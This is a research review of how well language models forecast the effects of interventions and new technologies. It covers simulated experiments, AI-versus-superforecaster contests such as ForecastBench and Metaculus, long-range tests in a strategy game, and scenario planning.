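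These models did predict overall vaccination rates quite well, and in Sweden they had some success predicting which individuals would be vaccinated. But a simple regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines predicted this about as well. Knowing who already likes vaccines doesn't show how many more people will get vaccinated if they are paid.

Two forecasts appeared successful. GPT-4o, without extra training, put the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points. Qwen3 32B came within 3 points of the effect of the smaller payment in Ghana. Both models may have been trained on the published results, so these could be cases of temporal leakage.

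The trials are too small to prove that the models learned nothing about the treatments. The measured results are noisy, so even a forecaster who knew the true effects could have had a typical error of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana. The simulations did not demonstrably improve on much simpler forecasts.

### Simulated groups

Committees and cabinets also respond to new technologies, so predicting how individuals behave isn't always enough. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated foreign-policy experiments by Kertzer and colleagues (2022). In the original experiments, participants made decisions alone, in groups of equals, or in groups where advisers spoke and a leader decided. One experiment tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved.

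GPT-4o played each member of 771 groups. The simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of the six group comparisons. Random guessing would do at least that well about 11 percent of the time. The experiments also test well-known biases, so someone who had only read a psychology textbook would probably have predicted most of the directions too.

The simulation failed to show which kinds of people respond most. Zhu and colleagues compared human and simulated results on 108 possible differences, such as whether a treatment affects people with certain traits more. The two agreed on 91, but only in showing no significant difference. The human results showed six significant differences and the simulated results showed eleven, with no overlap.

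Zhu and colleagues also tested whether simulated answers could correct a small human sample that overrepresented certain kinds of people. Adding the simulated answers reduced the error in 41 percent of tests but increased it on average. The researchers still recommend using simulations to choose which treatments to test on people, which requires much less accuracy than replacing human participants.

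### Why do the results differ?

The method probably explains part of the difference. A direct forecast can draw on what the model has read about similar trials, including how small their effects usually were. A simulation estimates the effect as a small difference between two large numbers. If the real vaccination rates are 70 percent without the intervention and 75 percent with it, and a model simulates 68 and 78, both rates are close but the simulated effect is 10 points instead of 5.

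Simulated people may also pay too much attention to the intervention, which stands out in a short prompt, while a real person may barely glance at a message about vaccines. For three of the models that Batistoni and colleagues trained on other studies, the wording of the treatment explained 61 to 72 percent of the variation in predictions for individuals, but it explained 0.2 percent of the variation in what real people did.

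But simulation alone can't explain the poor results, because Ashokkumar and colleagues also simulated people and found strong correlations. They pooled many studies, and a model's predictions can correlate strongly with the results across a pool while being useless for choosing between the options in any one study. Suppose one experiment has effects of 1, 2 and 3 points, and another has 11, 12 and 13. A model predicts 3, 2 and 1 for the first and 13, 12 and 11 for the second. It ranks the options backwards in both experiments, but its correlation across all six effects is 0.95.

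This is also a reason to be cautious about Vivalt's averages, which don't show how far to trust a forecast for a single trial. Because simulations exaggerate effects, some researchers propose using them only to rank interventions. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), such rankings are coarser than they look, and researchers need to compare them with human data to find out how much coarser.

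The models also differ, since Vivalt tested leading models from 2025 and 2026, while the simulations mainly used small or older ones. None of these studies compared direct forecasts and simulations from the same model on the same trials, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the method. Giving GPT-6 Astra both tasks for a few dozen new trials would be a good way to find out.

For now, someone who wants to know what an intervention will do should describe it in detail and ask a recent model for the size of the effect and a range. Building a simulated population takes more work, and there is less evidence that it gives the right answer.

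### What trials leave out

A treatment effect usually measures how people respond soon after they receive an intervention. The Swedish trial counted vaccinations within 30 days of eligibility, and the trial in Ghana ended within about two months. The climate experiment mostly measured what people said. These are responses to an immediate change, whereas commuters took years to move to the suburbs and shops took longer to follow.

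Trials also leave most of society unchanged. Suppose a trial gives 500 unemployed people a training course, and it helps more of them find work. If the government then trains 500,000 people, many may compete for the same jobs, employers may offer lower wages, and colleges may drop their own courses. The small trial would not show these effects, so a model could predict its results perfectly and still be wrong about the national programme.

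Two of the 39 papers that Vivalt first collected were closer to this kind of change. They studied school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with American food aid. Neither was a randomised trial, and two papers are too few to show whether models predict the effects of such policies well.

Forecasting the long-run results of trials would be a better test. Bernard collected forecasts of the effects seven trials would have five to ten years after they began. The forecasters could see only the early results. Experienced forecasters and academics did better than the public, but all three groups were overconfident. Models could answer the same questions, though the results may be in newer models' training data. The trials mainly follow the people who took part, so they would test forecasts of slow effects better than forecasts of how markets or governments respond.

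### How an error spreads

The earlier calculation considered only whether each link in a chain happens. Even if every link does, a forecaster can misjudge how large each effect is, and those errors multiply along the chain.

In an invented example, free bus passes lead 5 percent of commuters to stop driving. Each of those 5 percentage points cuts demand for city-centre parking by 2 percent, so demand falls by 10 percent. For each 1 percent fall in demand, landowners replace some parking with 10 flats, so they build 100 flats.

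| Forecast | Commuters who stop driving | Fall in parking demand | New flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All links correct | 5 in 100 | 10% | 100 |
| First link doubled, others correct | 10 in 100 | 20% | 200 |
| Every link 50 percent too high | 7.5 in 100 | 22.5% | 338 |
| First link doubled, second halved | 10 in 100 | 10% | 100 |

If a model's estimate of the first link is twice the true size, as GPT-4's was on average in the survey experiments, its final answer will be doubled too, even if the rest of its reasoning is perfect. Smaller errors in the same direction combine into a larger one. In the last row, the forecast is right only because two errors cancel, and it would probably be wrong in another city.

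A seemingly small error can also be large compared with the effect. If about half of commuters drive, Astra's median error of 0.053 standard deviations is 2.65 percentage points. An error of that size in the first link would change the forecast from 100 flats to 47 or 153. Astra's average error, 4.9 points, would change it to 2 or 198. Both calculations assume that the forecaster knows the other two links exactly, and trials like Vivalt's provide little evidence about those links.

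Real responses often have thresholds, which can make a forecasting error matter more or less. Suppose landowners will build flats only if parking demand falls by at least 15 percent. Demand actually falls by 10 percent, so they build nothing. A forecaster who predicts twice the true fall, 20 percent, wrongly expects new flats. If the threshold were 5 percent, the same error wouldn't change the prediction about whether they build.

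A city could test the first link by giving passes to a few hundred commuters and counting how many stop driving. It couldn't test the other two links that way, because few landowners would build in response to a few hundred empty parking spaces.

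## How do models compare with superforecasters?

The best AI forecasting systems now seem to be about as accurate as superforecasters on questions that someone else has written and that resolve within months. This is much weaker evidence of how well they forecast downstream effects, which usually take years to appear and which nobody may have thought to ask about.

### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that includes Tetlock, runs the best-known comparison, a continuous test called ForecastBench. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's original design. Every question is about something that hasn't happened yet, so the test avoids the leakage that spoils backtests.

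Forecasters get a new set of questions, currently 500, every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from public records such as share prices, inflation rates and counts of riots. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, give the example of whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual in the 30 days before a certain date. Forecasters answer each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

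The human baseline comes from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters spent nine days on 200 questions. Each began by forecasting 20 questions alone. About halfway through, they could read each other's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. On average, about eight people answered each question, and AI systems are compared with their median forecast.

Today's systems answer different questions from those the 2024 systems answered, and the new questions may be easier or harder, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. For a market question, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price. If one forecaster scores 0.03 on a question where the market scored 0.02, and another scores 0.25 where the market scored 0.30, the first has the better raw score, but the second has the better adjusted score (−0.05 versus 0.01). Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute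 uses a statistical model to estimate their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them.

### From a clear gap to a likely tie

In the original study, the best model did no better than the median member of the public, who scored 0.121. The gap to the superforecasters has narrowed since then:

| | Best AI forecaster | Its Brier score | Superforecasters' score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 round | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.122 | 0.096 | 0.026 |
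| October 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.101 | 0.081 | 0.020 |
| March 2026 | Cassi AI's system and Grok 4.20 (tied) | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.017 |

The 2024 scores are not adjusted for difficulty, but the later ones are. The superforecasters made their forecasts only once, but their score changes as the method changes and more questions resolve. It therefore makes more sense to compare scores within a row than between rows.

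In October 2025, a straight-line trend put parity between models and superforecasters in November 2026. In March 2026, *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) moved the projected date to May 2027, with a range from April 2026 to May 2028. Four months later, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

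The leading system, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model review their reasoning before it gives a final probability. The superforecasters were slightly ahead of it overall, but if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a lead at least this large about 41 percent of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so the evidence that they match superforecasters is weaker.

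Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about unusual events. It cautions that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), published on 19 November, still relies on the July results.

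### Metaculus's contests

In spring 2026, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems, or "bots", on 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus chooses professionals for their strong records on its site, so they are similar to superforecasters. It combined the forecasts within each group and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

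*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for every season so far. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
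| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result was a statistical tie (p = 0.935). There is no score for the second half of 2025, so it isn't clear whether the bots caught up suddenly or gradually. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

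Only the best bots have caught up; a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. A planner who asks an ordinary chatbot may get worse forecasts than these specialised systems produce, though Alexander thinks ordinary models are only about six months behind.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions open to people and machines. In the spring, two humans finished ahead of a bot from the company Preseen, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a bot a 15 percent chance of winning the summer cup. In September, AI systems took the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026), and an AI won the cup for the first time.

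Luck can strongly affect a contest with only fifty questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), written while bots led the summer cup, compares such contests to exhibition matches. De Neufville works with Preseen but doesn't think the results prove equality. The team comparison is better evidence, but it also can't rule out a small lead for either side. In the spring, for example, the data were compatible with anything from a professional lead of almost 5 points to a bot lead of more than 2.

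### An old baseline and many attempts

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, is the most persistent critic of ForecastBench. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, uses leaderboard figures that are now out of date. In those figures, superforecasters lead on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50 percent scores 50, and perfect forecasts score 100.

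Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that by August the index was 75.6 for superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. The superforecasters' index had fallen even though their forecasts hadn't changed, because it depends partly on the average difficulty of all the market questions, which had risen.

Good Judgment's objections to the design don't depend on those figures. The company's *Not So Fast*, published after the July announcement, repeats several of these objections. AI systems keep improving, while the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024. The superforecasters had little chance to update their forecasts and worked mostly alone, although research on superforecasting has found that teams beat individuals. The company normally assigns at least 16 people to a question, about twice as many as ForecastBench had on average.

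These are good reasons to doubt that ForecastBench measures superforecasters at their best. But Metaculus's 2026 contests, which don't depend on an old baseline, also ended in near ties. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that professionals led by a large margin, which was true in 2024 and 2025 but not in 2026.

Metaculus notes that human forecasters, including its professionals, now use language models. The contests may therefore show that bots can match people who use these models, which is a higher standard than matching people who work alone.

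Another objection is that AI developers get many attempts. In a survey quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one respondent pointed out that some system would eventually beat the superforecasters' score by chance. Suppose 50 systems are slightly worse than superforecasters, and each has a 5 percent chance of scoring higher through luck. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one system scores higher is about 92 percent.

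Dominus treats Cassi's system as a fair exception because the institute had named it before Dominus ran the analysis. But the system had already scored well on many of the same questions when the institute named it, so this doesn't fully answer the objection. Metaculus's method answers it better. Metaculus picks the ten bots by their results on one set of questions and compares them with the professionals on another, so a bot that was lucky on the first set has no advantage on the second.

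### Data-rich questions

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series, which suit models that can look up years of records in seconds. Good Judgment argues that many market questions suit them for the same reason. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which depends mostly on climate data. Good Judgment's clients more often ask about new situations with little data.

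One reply is that looking things up quickly and thoroughly is part of forecasting. De Neufville describes a bot that read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia. De Neufville thinks people often substitute judgment for analysis that would take them too long. If so, a forecaster that can do the analysis may need less judgment.

In Metaculus's spring contest, the bots beat the professionals on questions with numerical answers (a score of 3.47) but lost on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02). These results are consistent with bots doing best when there is data to look up, but the contest had only 21 numerical and nine multiple-choice questions.

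### Copying the market price

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, so a model can do well by copying that price. GPT-4.5, the leading model in October 2025, mostly did that. Its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus tested how much information forecasters add to the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. None did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

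Copying the price alone can't explain these two scores, however. Forecasters see a price that is ten days old by the due date, and submitting it unchanged would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index. Even the price on the due date would have scored only 72.3, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. The superforecasters also saw the prices in 2024, and one wrote that a price of 36 percent seemed about right.

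But Cassi's system does use the market price. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, explains that the system compares its forecast with the market's, and a model can revise the forecast if the two differ a lot. In an early 2026 version, this step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, when the gap to the superforecasters was 0.017.

Questions about downstream effects usually have no market price to start from. When the institute ran its own basic models on market questions, their median score was 68.1 with prices and 51.5 without, which is hardly better than always answering 50 percent. These models couldn't search the web, so a system like Cassi's would probably do much better than they did without prices. Metaculus's bots tied with the professionals without seeing their forecasts, which suggests the best systems don't need to copy those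 forecasts to do well.

### What carries over to downstream effects?

The questions in these contests have fixed wording, a resolution deadline, and an agreed way to settle the answer. Most of those that have resolved had short horizons. Metaculus's spring questions all resolved between January and May 2026, and Karger and colleagues' comparison with superforecasters covered horizons of up to 180 days.

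A claim like "delivery drones will weaken village life" has none of these features. To turn it into a forecasting question, someone has to choose a measure (such as the number of shops), a threshold, a set of villages and a date. Each choice leaves out part of the original claim. The answer would show only whether shops closed, not whether drones caused the closures. There may also be no useful past rate, because no village has had delivery drones for twenty years.

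Some of the skill probably carries over, because a forecaster still has to find evidence, weigh reasons for and against, and avoid overconfidence. If a downstream effect can be clearly measured and should appear within a year, the contests are fairly good evidence that a specialised system can give a useful probability. Alexander argues that researchers now need to find out how performance declines on less traditional questions. One example is how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, which is closer to a question about a second-order effect.

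ForecastBench's original study included one task that resembles a chain of effects. It paired questions and asked models for the probability of every combination, such as both events happening or only the first. The best model, GPT-4o, had a Brier score of 0.130. Superforecasters hadn't answered the paired questions, so the researchers multiplied the superforecasters' forecasts for the individual questions as if the events were independent, which gave a much better score of 0.076. Newer models may do much better on paired questions, but matching superforecasters on single questions doesn't show that they do.

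Answers about slow change are hard to judge, as an example from the blog Astral Codex Ten shows. Two AI forecasting systems and a human superforecaster estimated the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7 percent, Preseen's gave 8.8 percent, and the superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent, depending on how one read the question.

According to FutureSearch's answer, someone has to develop effective treatments or air-cleaning technology, regulators have to approve any new drugs, and then enough people have to use the treatments or technology. The answer cost $8 and took five minutes, far less money and time than a team of people would need. But the three forecasters could agree and still all be wrong, perhaps because they relied on similar evidence, and nobody will know before 2040 whether they were right.

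### Someone has to think of the question

Forecasting contests supply the questions, so they don't test whether a forecaster would have thought of them. Thinking of the question is often the hardest part of anticipating a downstream effect.

ForecastBench's automatically generated questions are especially limited because they can only cover things that somebody already measures, and a new technology's most important effects may be on things that nobody measures yet.

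Good Judgment reported in April that models in its trials wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data, had ambiguous rules for deciding the answer, or missed the political context that would have made them useful. The company published no scores from these trials, and it has a commercial interest in human question writers being needed. Newer models may do better.

The earlier studies showed that models can list many possible effects. Writing a good question also requires choosing an effect that matters and a way to measure it. A contest could test this by having people and models write questions about a new technology, without telling the judges who wrote each one. The judges could check immediately whether each question was clear enough to settle, and a few years later check which questions had identified changes that turned out to be important.

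A single probability also leaves out much of what a decision-maker needs. De Neufville points out that people need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less likely. A mayor who learns there is a 30 percent chance that village shops will close still doesn't know whether to subsidise the shops, restrict the drones or do nothing.

### Superforecasters at long range

Matching superforecasters would be less impressive on long-range questions, because there is little evidence of how accurate superforecasters are beyond about three years. The best evidence at that range is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about risks such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the nearer-term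 questions had resolved, and the superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall.

Bernard's study of long-run trial effects tested forecasts further into the future, but its forecasters could see the trials' early results, and nobody has comparable results when a technology is new.

Astral Codex Ten doubts that superforecasters would do better than other thoughtful people on questions such as how mass immigration will change Western society over several decades. No long record of scored forecasts exists to settle this. A model's agreement with superforecasters on such questions therefore shows that it reasons somewhat like them, but not that either is right.

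In July 2024, ForecastBench's superforecasters also gave probabilities for dates three, five and ten years ahead. The first of these forecasts will come due in July 2027 and the last in 2034. Because they concern the dataset questions, they will show how well superforecasters predict changes in existing statistics up to a decade ahead, but not whether superforecasters can foresee effects that nobody measures yet.

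## Are more capable models better at long-range forecasts?

More capable models usually forecast better, but they may do worse when something grows faster and faster and then stops. In tests from May 2026, stronger models made larger errors on long-range forecasts of this kind. In a later test in November, stronger models made smaller errors, but that test used simulated epidemics, which gave the models much more information about where the growth would end.

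New technologies often grow quickly and then level off. Sales may double every year until most people who want the product have it, a regulator steps in, or the public turns against it. Many downstream effects depend on when growth slows. If drones end up delivering a twentieth of rural groceries, village shops may lose little business, but if they deliver half, many shops could close. A forecaster who gets the first five years right but misjudges when growth will level off will probably be wrong about the shops too.

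### A game with a hidden future

The June 2026 version of *ForecastBench-Sim* uses the strategy game Freeciv to test long-range forecasts without a long wait. The researchers paused 11 games at turn 60 and gave each model a roughly 300-line report on the game so far, including every civilisation's cities, territory, technologies and treasury. The models answered questions about seven later turns, from 90 to 270. Each game was new, so the models couldn't have seen the answers beforehand.

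There were 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 numerical ones. For each numerical question, a model gave five estimates. The outcome should fall below the lowest estimate 10 percent of the time and above the highest 10 percent of the time.

Nine models that the researchers examined closely made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60, so they were able to read the report. Their forecasts got worse for later turns. Their average Brier score rose from 0.205 for turn 90 to 0.264 for turn 270, which is slightly worse than always answering 50 percent. Their error on numerical questions grew almost fivefold.

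The researchers measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated the rank correlation between capability and forecasting performance, which is +1 if the more capable model always forecasts better and −1 if it always forecasts worse. On the yes-or-no questions, the correlation was +0.48.

To test whether models could forecast the effects of a change, the researchers copied a saved game, turned one civilisation into a republic or gave it 500 gold, and played on. All nine models forecast the changed games better, on average, when they were told about the change. But Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.360 (lower is better) on the republic questions. It scored 0.165 when the researchers replaced the republic with a meaningless condition, so the conditional wording didn't cause the poor score.

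The test provides little evidence about how models compare with people. Ten volunteers answered 24 of the numerical questions, and their combined forecasts were no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

### Scoring a range of outcomes

Numerical forecasts need a different score from the Brier score. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole forecast with the outcome, and lower is better:

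CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or less. H(x) is 1 if the outcome was x or less, and 0 if it wasn't. The squared difference between them is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be x or less?", so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible x. If a forecaster is certain of one number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

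Suppose two forecasters estimate how many delivery drones a country will have in ten years. The cautious one gives an 80 percent chance of 20,000 and a 20 percent chance of 40,000. The bold one gives even chances of 20,000 and 200,000. Then a new law stops the growth at 20,000. For any number between 20,000 and 200,000, the bold forecaster gave a 50 percent chance that the total would be at or below that number, so the bold forecaster's CRPS is (0.5 − 1)² × 180,000 = 45,000. The cautious forecaster's CRPS is (0.8 − 1)² × 20,000 = 800.

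In a second country, both make the same forecasts, but growth continues to 100,000:

| Invented example | CRPS, growth stops at 20,000 | CRPS, growth reaches 100,000 | Average CRPS | Average Brier score for "more than 30,000?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious forecaster | 800 | 72,800 | 36,800 | 0.34 |
| Bold forecaster | 45,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 | 0.25 |

The bold forecaster does better on the yes-or-no question and worse on the CRPS. High estimates of 40,000 and 200,000 count the same on the yes-or-no question, because both are above 30,000.

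### When growth breaks

A companion study from May 2026 compared 28 real models on the numerical questions from the game, and the pattern was similar. For turn 90, more capable models tended to have better CRPS scores, with a correlation of +0.67. For later turns they tended to have worse scores, with correlations of −0.36 at turn 210 and −0.42 at turn 270.

The pattern appeared in quantities that can fall. At turn 270, the correlation was −0.46 for treasuries and −0.36 for territory, but only about −0.1 for population and the number of cities. It was slightly positive for the number of technologies, which can't fall in this game. Only the correlation for treasuries was statistically significant on its own.

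Treasuries are a good example of growth that later reverses. In 91 percent of cases, they ended more than 40 percent below their peak, so their early growth is a poor guide to their final size. In one game, the Afghani treasury rose from 50 gold to 279 by turn 60, with most of the increase in the last 25 turns. Extending that curve would give a forecast of thousands of gold by turn 270. On the longest forecasts, about half of treasuries finished below the models' lowest estimates, when only a tenth should have.

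To isolate the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics. They gave the models 60 days of rising case numbers, without a label, and had them forecast up to 210 days ahead. Partway through, an intervention cut transmission by 30 to 70 percent. More capable models were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. For a comparison series that rose in a straight line and then dropped, the correlation was +0.61. A sudden drop alone therefore doesn't seem to put stronger models at a disadvantage, but a drop after accelerating growth does. The researchers didn't test accelerating growth without a later drop.

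The pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but not influenza. The researchers chose the first three because growth was known to have broken from its earlier trend, so these cases can't show how often stronger models do worse in ordinary use. The data also covered only 12 hyperinflations and 19 housing markets.

Measles is a fairer test, because the researchers used all 1,339 American state records from 1928 to 1962 that were complete enough and had more than a handful of cases. The correlation was −0.40 for forecasts 16 weeks ahead. But this result depends heavily on three models from the French company Mistral, which were only moderately capable but forecast measles very well. Without them, the correlation shrinks to −0.20, which could easily be chance.

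### Too low, then far too high

The more capable models seem to do worse because they extend accelerating growth further. Even so, the models' highest estimates were too low more often than they should have been. Outcomes should have fallen below these estimates 90 percent of the time, but did so only 61 percent of the time on the longest game forecasts and 21 percent of the time for measles. The more capable models gave higher top estimates, which brought them closer to the 90 percent target. But when growth stopped, some of those estimates were so far off that the errors outweighed this improvement.

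In a comparison of four versions of Llama 3.1, an older model from Meta, the larger model did worse than the smaller one on the simulated epidemics, and instruction tuning made both worse. At 210 days, the large model had a median error of about 23,000 cases with tuning and 680 without it. The large tuned version's average error was about 36 million billion cases, even with the most extreme results excluded, although the simulated populations had at most a million people.

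No health official would act on a forecast like that, so some of the negative correlation may come from absurd answers that a user would discard, or that a model wouldn't give if told that the numbers counted people. But the median error also grew a lot in the large version, so a few absurd answers don't explain the whole problem.

Telling the models what the numbers represented fixed the problem for COVID-19 and reduced it for house prices, measles and the simulated epidemics. It didn't help with hyperinflation, although the models could recall the history. When the researchers asked four models what was happening to a country's economy in a given period, 46 of 48 answers identified the crisis. The other two were about Indonesia from 1993 to 1997 and correctly described the boom before the collapse. Yet when forecasting, the models still followed the trend, and an explicit hint that it might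 break made their forecast ranges worse.

More reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem either. The epidemic, housing and inflation tests used the lowest reasoning settings, which could have disadvantaged the strongest models. But in the game, 11 of the models reasoned as they normally would, and the correlation among them was −0.56. That is worse than for the full group, though with so few models it could be chance. When the researchers gave three of the strongest models much more time to reason about measles, the models' long-range errors barely changed.

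Yes-or-no scoring hides this problem. The researchers took the models' numerical forecasts for the four game quantities that can fall and converted them into probabilities that the outcome would be above the median. More capable models did better on this measure (+0.50) but worse when the same forecasts were scored with the CRPS (−0.51). For measles, the result flipped at every threshold they tried. A model that predicts five million cases and one that predicts a thousand both get full credit for a correct forecast of "more than 500". ForecastBench uses yes-or-no questions, so a model could match superforecasters there and still have this problem.

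### The November test

The November version of *ForecastBench-Sim* covers newer models and shows a different pattern. It includes 24 models, up to Claude Fable, and replays each saved game 1,000 times to measure how likely each outcome was. More capable models did better on the game's numerical questions at every forecast distance, with an overall correlation of +0.59. They also did better on a new set of simulated epidemics (+0.75), including when part of the population was vaccinated (+0.67).

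| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Fable |
| Longest game forecast | 210 turns | 150 turns |
| Numerical questions about treasuries | Yes | No |
| Capability and accuracy in the game | +0.67 at the shortest distance, −0.42 at the longest | +0.59 overall |
| Information about the epidemics | Unlabelled case numbers | Population, infection rate, length of illness |
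| Longest epidemic forecast | 210 days | 40 days |
| Capability and accuracy in epidemics | −0.62 | +0.75 |

The different result can't be due only to newer models outgrowing the problem. Nine of the models appear in both tests, and the more capable of these nine also tended to do better in the November game results, with a correlation of about +0.53. Nine models are too few to be sure, but this suggests that the change in questions mattered as well.

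For the epidemics, the most likely reason is that the November models were given information about what would limit growth, while the May models had to guess that a limit existed. The November report included the region's population of 5,000 and how fast the disease spread, so the models could work out when it would run out of people to infect. It also announced the vaccination campaign in advance.

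The game results are harder to explain. The shorter distance can't explain them on its own, because in May the correlation was already negative at 150 turns. Leaving out treasuries probably contributed, since they showed the pattern most strongly. The simplest way to find out would be to give the newest models the May questions, which nobody has done.

More capable models can outperform weaker ones and still forecast poorly. On the game's numerical questions, none of the 24 models beat a simple rule that adds the average change seen in the other games to the current value. The best model's error was almost six times as large as the rule's, though the comparison is a little unfair because the models hadn't seen the other games. On the epidemics, only seven models beat a forecast from standard textbook equations that used only information in the report.

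The models also still underestimated growth. Outcomes exceeded their 75th-percentile estimates in 56 percent of the longest game forecasts and 82 percent of the 20-week measles forecasts. If the estimates were well calibrated, this would happen at most 25 percent of the time.

One part of the test is close to forecasting second-order effects. After making a forecast, the models received one fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilisation had lost three cities, and could revise their answer. Where the fact made a real difference, they revised in the right direction 86 to 94 percent of the time. But they often revised by the wrong amount, so on average the new forecasts were no better than the originals. Similarly, a model may correctly predict that drones will hurt village shops but be badly wrong about how much.

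### From epidemics to technologies

None of these tests used the spread of a technology, so applying their results to technology is an inference. The comparison with epidemics is reasonable, because people often adopt a product after seeing others use it, and growth slows as fewer people remain to adopt it. But a question about delivery drones tells the model which technology it is forecasting, and its training data describes many products that boomed and then levelled off. That information may be enough for the model to predict a slowdown, as with COVID-19, or it may describe past booms accurately and still predict continued growth, as with hyperinflation.

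Saturation should be the easiest kind of break to handle, because a user can state the limit in the question: no more than 100 percent of households can own a drone. Regulation and backlash can stop growth at 5 percent or at 60, and early sales figures contain little information about which it will be. These breaks are closer to the unannounced interventions in the May test, where the stronger models did worst.

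Researchers could test whether stronger models overestimate the adoption of new technologies by giving models of varying strength early sales figures for a few hundred little-known products, including many that flopped. The models would estimate how many households owned each product 10 and 20 years later, first from unlabelled numbers and then with the product's name. Comparing the two sets of estimates would show whether knowing the product helps. The test would cover only adoption, not its downstream effects.

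## What do models add to scenario planning and to advice for decision-makers?

Language models help planners read more reports, draft faster and list more possible effects. It is unclear whether this gives them better foresight, because most researchers who study it count ideas or ask participants how satisfied they were. In the best comparison with real outcomes, models beat managers and investors, but the task was to predict how much money crowdfunding projects would raise within weeks.

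### Rings around a change

Scenario planners usually start by listing forces that could change an organisation's surroundings. They pick the ones that matter most and are hardest to predict, combine them into three or four contrasting futures, and ask how the current plan would fare in each. A county deciding whether to license grocery drones might imagine one future in which nearly everyone uses them and another in which residents protest about the noise. An option that works well in every future is called a "no-regret move".

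Many planners draw a futures wheel to work through downstream effects. HAX Design's *Foresight Canvas*, a guide for designers, credits this method to Jerome Glenn. A team writes the change in the middle of a sheet and its direct effects in a ring around it. The team then asks what each effect would lead to, writes the answers in a second ring, and repeats the step for a third. If the change is drone delivery to a village, the first ring might include "groceries arrive without a trip", the second "villagers buy less at the shop", and the third "the shop closes".

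If a team draws three effects from the centre of a futures wheel and three more from each later effect, the first three rings contain 3, 9 and 27 effects. If every link has a probability of 0.7, each effect in the third ring has a 34 percent chance of happening, so the team should expect about nine of the 27 to happen. But an ordinary wheel has no probabilities, so it doesn't show which effects are most likely.

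### Judging a scenario by the decision

Planners usually judge a scenario by whether it changes a decision. The futurist Amy Webb, quoted in Business Data Solutions' *Webb — Bringing True Strategic Foresight Back to Business* (2026), says the goal of scenarios "isn't to be right or wrong" but to improve the company's actions. The foresight experts interviewed for Hammarsten's *Strategic Foresight Takes More than Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also want scenario work to inform decisions rather than become a separate exercise.

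This standard makes sense because a planner who prepares for four contrasting futures knows that most of them won't happen. Marking three of the four wrong would ignore how they helped the planner, since one of those three may have led the company to buy a useful option.

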